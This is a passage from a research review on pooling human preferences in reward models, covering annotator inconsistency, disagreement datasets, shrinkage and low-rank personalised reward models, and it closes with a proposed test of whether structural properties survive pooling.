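These experiments measure whether the policy improves and whether the reward model picks the right answer, but neither measure shows whether separability survives. A model can rank most pairs correctly while giving plain style four points in one case and one point in another, because plain style raises the score in both.

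A direct test would use four versions of an answer that differ only in correctness and style, and compute

r(correct plain) − r(correct ornate) − r(wrong plain) + r(wrong ornate).

The prompt's offset cancels, and the result is zero if the score is additive in these two features. The result for an ensemble's mean score is the average of the members' results, so the formula for shared errors applies here too. Suppose people's preferences are additive and each member departs from additivity at random, with a root-mean-square departure of one point. The mean of five independent members then departs by about 0.45 points, or about 0.77 if the members' departures have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging does not reduce a departure that all members share.

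Averaging can therefore preserve a structure that all members share and restore one that individual members have partly lost. The minimum and the variance penalty don't reliably do either, because they can create dependence between features even when every member is additive.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study structure directly, though for two conflicting rewards instead of an ensemble. In one of their examples, an assistant books flights for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. If her statement implies weights of −1 for each dollar and −9 for each hour, and her past choices imply the reverse, an assistant that averages the weights chooses the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead keep a range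 of possible rewards that covers all the trade-offs in between, so the assistant can ask Alice which she prefers.

They also want the combined rewards to preserve the behaviour on a feature whenever both sources lead to the same one. For instance, if both imply that a household robot should wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't need to ask. But they note that this requirement causes harm when both sources are wrong about the same feature, and that protecting against such errors leaves the robot with less guidance.

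## What do data from many annotators show?

The theorems about pooling assume that each annotator's preferences have a certain property, but real annotators' preferences may lack it. Few studies have checked whether they have it, partly because most datasets contain only a few judgments per person.

### Do people give the same answer twice?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared pairs of AI responses and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

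The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice as partly random, so the same person may give different answers to the same comparison. If one response scores 1.4 points higher than the other, a person picks it 80% of the time and gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. An inconsistent annotator can therefore still have additive scores. Inconsistency threatens the structural properties when it follows a pattern, for example when the order of the responses affects the choice.

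People seem more consistent when they describe responses than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they later rated the same pairs in reverse order, 16 of 24 ratings were identical and the rest differed by one point.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated judgments in existing data. One source was PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies on a scale up to 100. The same person had scored both exchanges in 683 nearly identical pairs, and in 20% of those pairs the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

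Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such scores express no preference. They examined 44 inconsistent scores for identical exchanges and judged that 25 were of this kind, but they selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figure doesn't show how common the problem is. A score can also change because someone uses the scale differently from one day to the next. That would matter less if the person compared two responses directly, since both would shift together.

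Annotators may not remember which response they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some praised the rejected response. Wu takes this as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. However, the page didn't show the other response for comparison, and nobody had to choose again, so participants could have had stable preferences but a poor memory for unfamiliar text.

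### Wording, order and a third option

PluriHarms, the other dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning but different wording. In 17% of 281 cases, the same annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

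These inconsistencies affect pooled results instead of averaging out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may be an artefact, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

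The order in which options are presented also affects people's choices. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey about AI policy, people who compared two proposals chose the first one 55.8% of the time. In a Bradley–Terry model, this is equivalent to adding about 0.23 points to the first option's score. Randomising the order stops this advantage from favouring either option overall, but makes preferences look slightly weaker than they are.

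*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a way to test whether a third option affects how a judge ranks two others. The judge ranks responses A, B and C, and then A, B and D, with A and B presented in the same positions both times. If the ranking of A relative to B changes, the third option may be responsible. Judges based on Llama 3, a family of language models, reversed their ranking of A and B in about 6–17% of cases.

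The closest evidence about people comes from *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024), where participants rated the credibility of search results about COVID-19. Both people and language models showed a decoy effect, in which one piece of misinformation makes another seem more credible. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a third response changes people's preference between two AI responses, so it is still an assumption that annotators' preferences are context-independent.

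There is slightly more evidence on separability, though again not about AI responses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* varied three features of each policy proposal and tested whether the effect of one depended on another. None of the three pairwise interactions was statistically significant in the main test, though one was in a more complex model (p = 0.03). This fits additive preferences, but the test concerns the average respondent, and different people's interactions could cancel out if they ran in opposite directions. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separable dimensions and handling each differently, which is easier to justify if people's preferences are separable.

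People's stated priorities don't reliably predict what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued with the features they rewarded in 29,347 responses, and found mostly weak links. Some of the measures were crude, such as using variety of vocabulary to measure creativity, but the result is still a reason for caution about Flanigan and Si's proposal to use stated priorities to interpret people's comparisons.

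### How much do annotators disagree?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and 39% of the pairs were contested. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, and 24% were contested. (They didn't count a pair as contested if everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.)

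They then read samples of the contested pairs to look for causes, and a pair could have several:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between annotators reflects individual tastes, not noise. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise alone can produce frequent disagreement. If four annotators have identical tastes and each independently picks the better response 80% of the time, at least one will still disagree with the others on about 59% of pairs. An obvious difference in length between two responses also doesn't prove that length caused the disagreement.

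Saravanan and colleagues' method of asking people the same question twice could help separate the two explanations, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets rarely contain such repeats. Participants in Wu's experiment agreed with a dataset's existing labels 56% of the time, while people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their own earlier judgments 68% of the time. The gap suggests some lasting disagreement, but the two studies used different people and responses.

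One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each of them the same question again may not reveal this difference, because both can answer consistently under their own interpretation.

### What pooled models do with contested pairs

Reward models often fail to reflect disagreement among annotators, whatever its cause. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between the model's scores for two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on which was better. The gap was still 1.34 when some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 when most annotators saw a tie.

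Training on every annotator's judgment separately made the model less decisive, but it also reduced the gap to 0.68 for pairs on which people agreed. Reward models that predict a range of scores for each response were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

Studying how individual preferences combine requires data that link each judgment to a person. The PRISM dataset does this for about 27,000 comparisons, but the median annotator made only 19, and no two people judged the same prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. The median annotator made 67, and at least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 prompts.

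The responses that annotators choose between limit what we can learn from such data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and found that many in every country preferred answers that expressed traditional values. But when language models produced four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included such an answer. Asking a single model to write four answers with diverse values raised this share to 60%. In experiments with a language model as the annotator, standard training methods could learn a preference for particular values from the more varied responses but could hardly do so from the usual ones.

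The same limit applies to combinations of features. If traditional answers never appear in both short and long versions, nobody can tell whether the preferred length depends on the values an answer expresses.

### Fitting a model to a few labels

A common way to fit a model to one person's few, noisy judgments is shrinkage, which moves each person's estimate towards the group average:

shrunken estimate = ω · own estimate + (1 − ω) · group average, with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

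Here τ² is the variance of the true values across people, and V is the variance of the error in this person's own estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the average. The fewer labels someone provides, the larger V is and the further their estimate moves.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used shrinkage to correct for differences in how 1,394 PRISM participants use the rating scale. One reward model scores every response, and a multiplier and an offset for each person convert those scores into predicted ratings. The typical error was 25.5 points out of 100 when everyone had the same conversion, 23.7 when each person's conversion was estimated separately, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Six demographic characteristics, including age and education, explained almost none of the differences between people.

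This method cannot represent different tastes, because a positive multiplier never changes which response a person ranks first. Averaging the converted scores also gives the same ranking as the original reward model. A model needs at least two underlying rewards to represent people who disagree about which response is better.

### Low-rank reward models

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared "basis" rewards:

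rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y).

R₁ to R_B are the basis rewards, and person i's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. The model is called low-rank because a table of everyone's scores for every response has at most B independent rows. Training fits the basis rewards and all the weights together, using the logistic loss on each person's comparisons. For a new person, the basis rewards stay fixed and only the weights are learned. In the main experiments, a separate linear reward model for each person would have needed 4,096 weights per person.

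Suppose there are two basis rewards, with the same scores as the two annotators in an earlier example:

| | Long technical | Short technical | Long casual | Short casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| R₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

If a person gives R₁ a weight of w and R₂ a weight of 1 − w, their score for a long technical answer exceeds that for a short one by 4w − 1. For casual answers, the difference is 4w − 3. A new annotator now makes one choice about length on each topic:

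| Technical | Casual | Best-fitting w |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | 1 |
| Long | Short | 0.5 |
| Short | Short | 0 |
| Short | Long | 0.5 |

Two choices are enough to distinguish the first three annotators. But no weight w can represent the fourth, because w would have to be both below 1/4 and above 3/4. The best fit is 0.5, which predicts the opposite of both choices. More data from this annotator wouldn't help unless the developer also changed the basis rewards.

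### Structure that comes from the model

As with other linear scores, averaging several such models amounts to averaging their weights:

average score = w̄₁R₁ + … + w̄_B R_B.

The average weights are also nonnegative and sum to 1, so the pooled reward could be a single person's. This is true whatever the real annotators are like.

If no basis reward depends on style when the answer is wrong, then no fitted annotator's reward will either, and neither will the average. A researcher who tested these models would find that this conditional indifference survives pooling perfectly, even if half the real annotators care about style in wrong answers. The same is true of additive separability. Requiring nonnegative weights also creates unanimity, because if all the basis rewards rank one response above another, every annotator's model must too.

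Ordinal separability can still fail, as in the earlier example with these scores. Annotators with w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 both have separable preferences, but the preferences at their average, w = 0.5, are not separable.

Shrinkage partly pools personal models as they are fitted, so it can have the same effect before anyone combines them. If the second annotator's weight moves halfway towards a group average of 0.5, it becomes 0.7. The fitted model then gives higher scores to short casual answers, although the annotator always prefers long ones.

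*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the low-rank assumption to changes in a network's parameters. Averaging the parameters of several people's models then produces another model in the same family, but averaging the models' scores may not.

### Are personal models more accurate?

Accuracy here is the share of a person's choices that a model predicts correctly. Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a single Bradley–Terry model on three datasets:

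| Data | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 annotators | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PRISM, 1,286 annotators | 62.5% | 71.0% |

The first row is weak evidence about people, because Bose and colleagues built the simulated users as weighted sums of ten reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The PRISM result is much more surprising because LoRe was as accurate for new people as for those whose data had trained the basis rewards, even though each person supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. Two other personalization methods were much less accurate for new people than for people in their training data.

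*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) reached a different conclusion about personal models, though it didn't test LoRe. On PRISM comparisons chosen to be controversial, pooled models were right about 62–64% of the time, compared with 54–58% for three kinds of personal model. The pooled models had the advantage of training on a larger, unfiltered dataset. Adding descriptions of each user to the pooled models made no clear difference.

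More labels per person should help. In *DesignPref* (2025), a study of visual designs, each designer provided 600 labels in about 90 minutes. Models that used a designer's own labels predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on 20 times as many labels from the whole group, although the best reached only 60% accuracy. If designers had differed only by chance, the model trained on more labels should have predicted better, so this result is good evidence of lasting differences in taste.

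People's inconsistency limits how accurate any model can be. If they repeat 68% of their choices, as in the three-day test, even a perfect model of each person could predict at most 80% of single choices on average. Current models are well below that. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models' scores for personalised responses correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, and trained annotators agreed only moderately.

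### A direct test

A direct test of whether the properties survive pooling would have these steps:

1. Write several versions of an answer to each prompt, covering every combination of features such as correctness, length and style.
2. Have each person compare the versions, with an option to report no preference. Repeat some comparisons on another day, and sometimes add a third response.
3. Fit a model to each person that is flexible enough to violate every property.
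4. Test each property in the personal models.
5. Pool the labels, choice probabilities, scores, policies or weights, and run the same tests on the result.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Context-independence | Does a new third response change the choice between two others more often than simple repetition does? |
| Ordinal separability | Does the same style win whatever the other features are? |
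| Additive separability | Is the score gap between the two styles the same whatever the other features are? |
| Conditional indifference | Do people report no preference about the style of wrong answers? |
| Unanimity | When everyone repeatedly prefers one response, does the pooled model score it higher? |

Testing whether one person values plain style differently in correct and wrong answers would take many judgments from that person. Suppose they pick the plain version of an answer about 70% of the time. A researcher would need roughly 75 comparisons between correct answers and 75 between wrong ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference in log-odds. That is 150 comparisons for one person and one pair of features, far more than the median annotator supplied in PRISM or Community Alignment. *DesignPref* shows that people can provide this many, though reading text takes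 longer than looking at designs.

Careless errors can make preferences look non-additive when they aren't. Suppose plain style is worth one point to someone and correctness three, so a correct plain answer leads a wrong ornate one by four. If the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, these gaps appear to be 0.78, 1.83 and 2.05, and the first two no longer add up to the third. Comparing answers that differ in only one feature avoids this problem, because the errors shrink equal gaps equally. Ordinary accuracy checks might not reveal this shrinkage. When Wu reversed 10% of a training set's labels at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores.

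Researchers could also simulate annotators whose preferences satisfy a property exactly, fit models to the same number of simulated labels, and count how often the test wrongly reports a violation.

No published study seems to have carried out the whole test. Nasipuri and colleagues did part of it for unanimity, using the Habermas Machine data. They counted how many unanimous preferences a pooled model reversed, but did not fit a model to each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits low-rank personal models and has them vote on a set of responses. The choice of voting rule and voters can substantially change which response wins. However, the annotators are simulated, with weights on six moral values such as care and loyalty, and the study doesn't test whether properties of the personal models survive the vote.
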